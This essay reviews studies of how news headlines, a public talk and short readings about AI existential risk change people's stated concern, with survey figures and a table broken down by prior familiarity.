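If people build their answers from a handful of ideas, giving them a new idea should change their answers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk, while a control group read none.

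In two of the experiments, the headlines raised people's average rating of how capable AI was of causing such a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A rise of a quarter of a point is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. If a quarter of the people who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were "not very concerned" had moved up to "somewhat", the share at least somewhat concerned would have risen by about 6 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the scales differ, but five alarming headlines in a row seem to shift opinion modestly. Participants in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

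An hour of argument had a similar average effect on a very different audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% chose the same range both times.

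| Heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their estimates the most, as we would expect if a new idea counts for more when people have few others to weigh against it. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between these groups' estimates beforehand, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. Most Americans are probably more like the newcomers than the experts. But the groups were tiny, everyone had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for.

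That last problem is worse when researchers ask people directly whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% said that about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Travis M. instead measured general concern before and after people read about all sixteen dangers, and found no increase. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang studied job loss, a nearer worry than catastrophe. They gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060, and those who saw earlier dates were only slightly more worried about their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).
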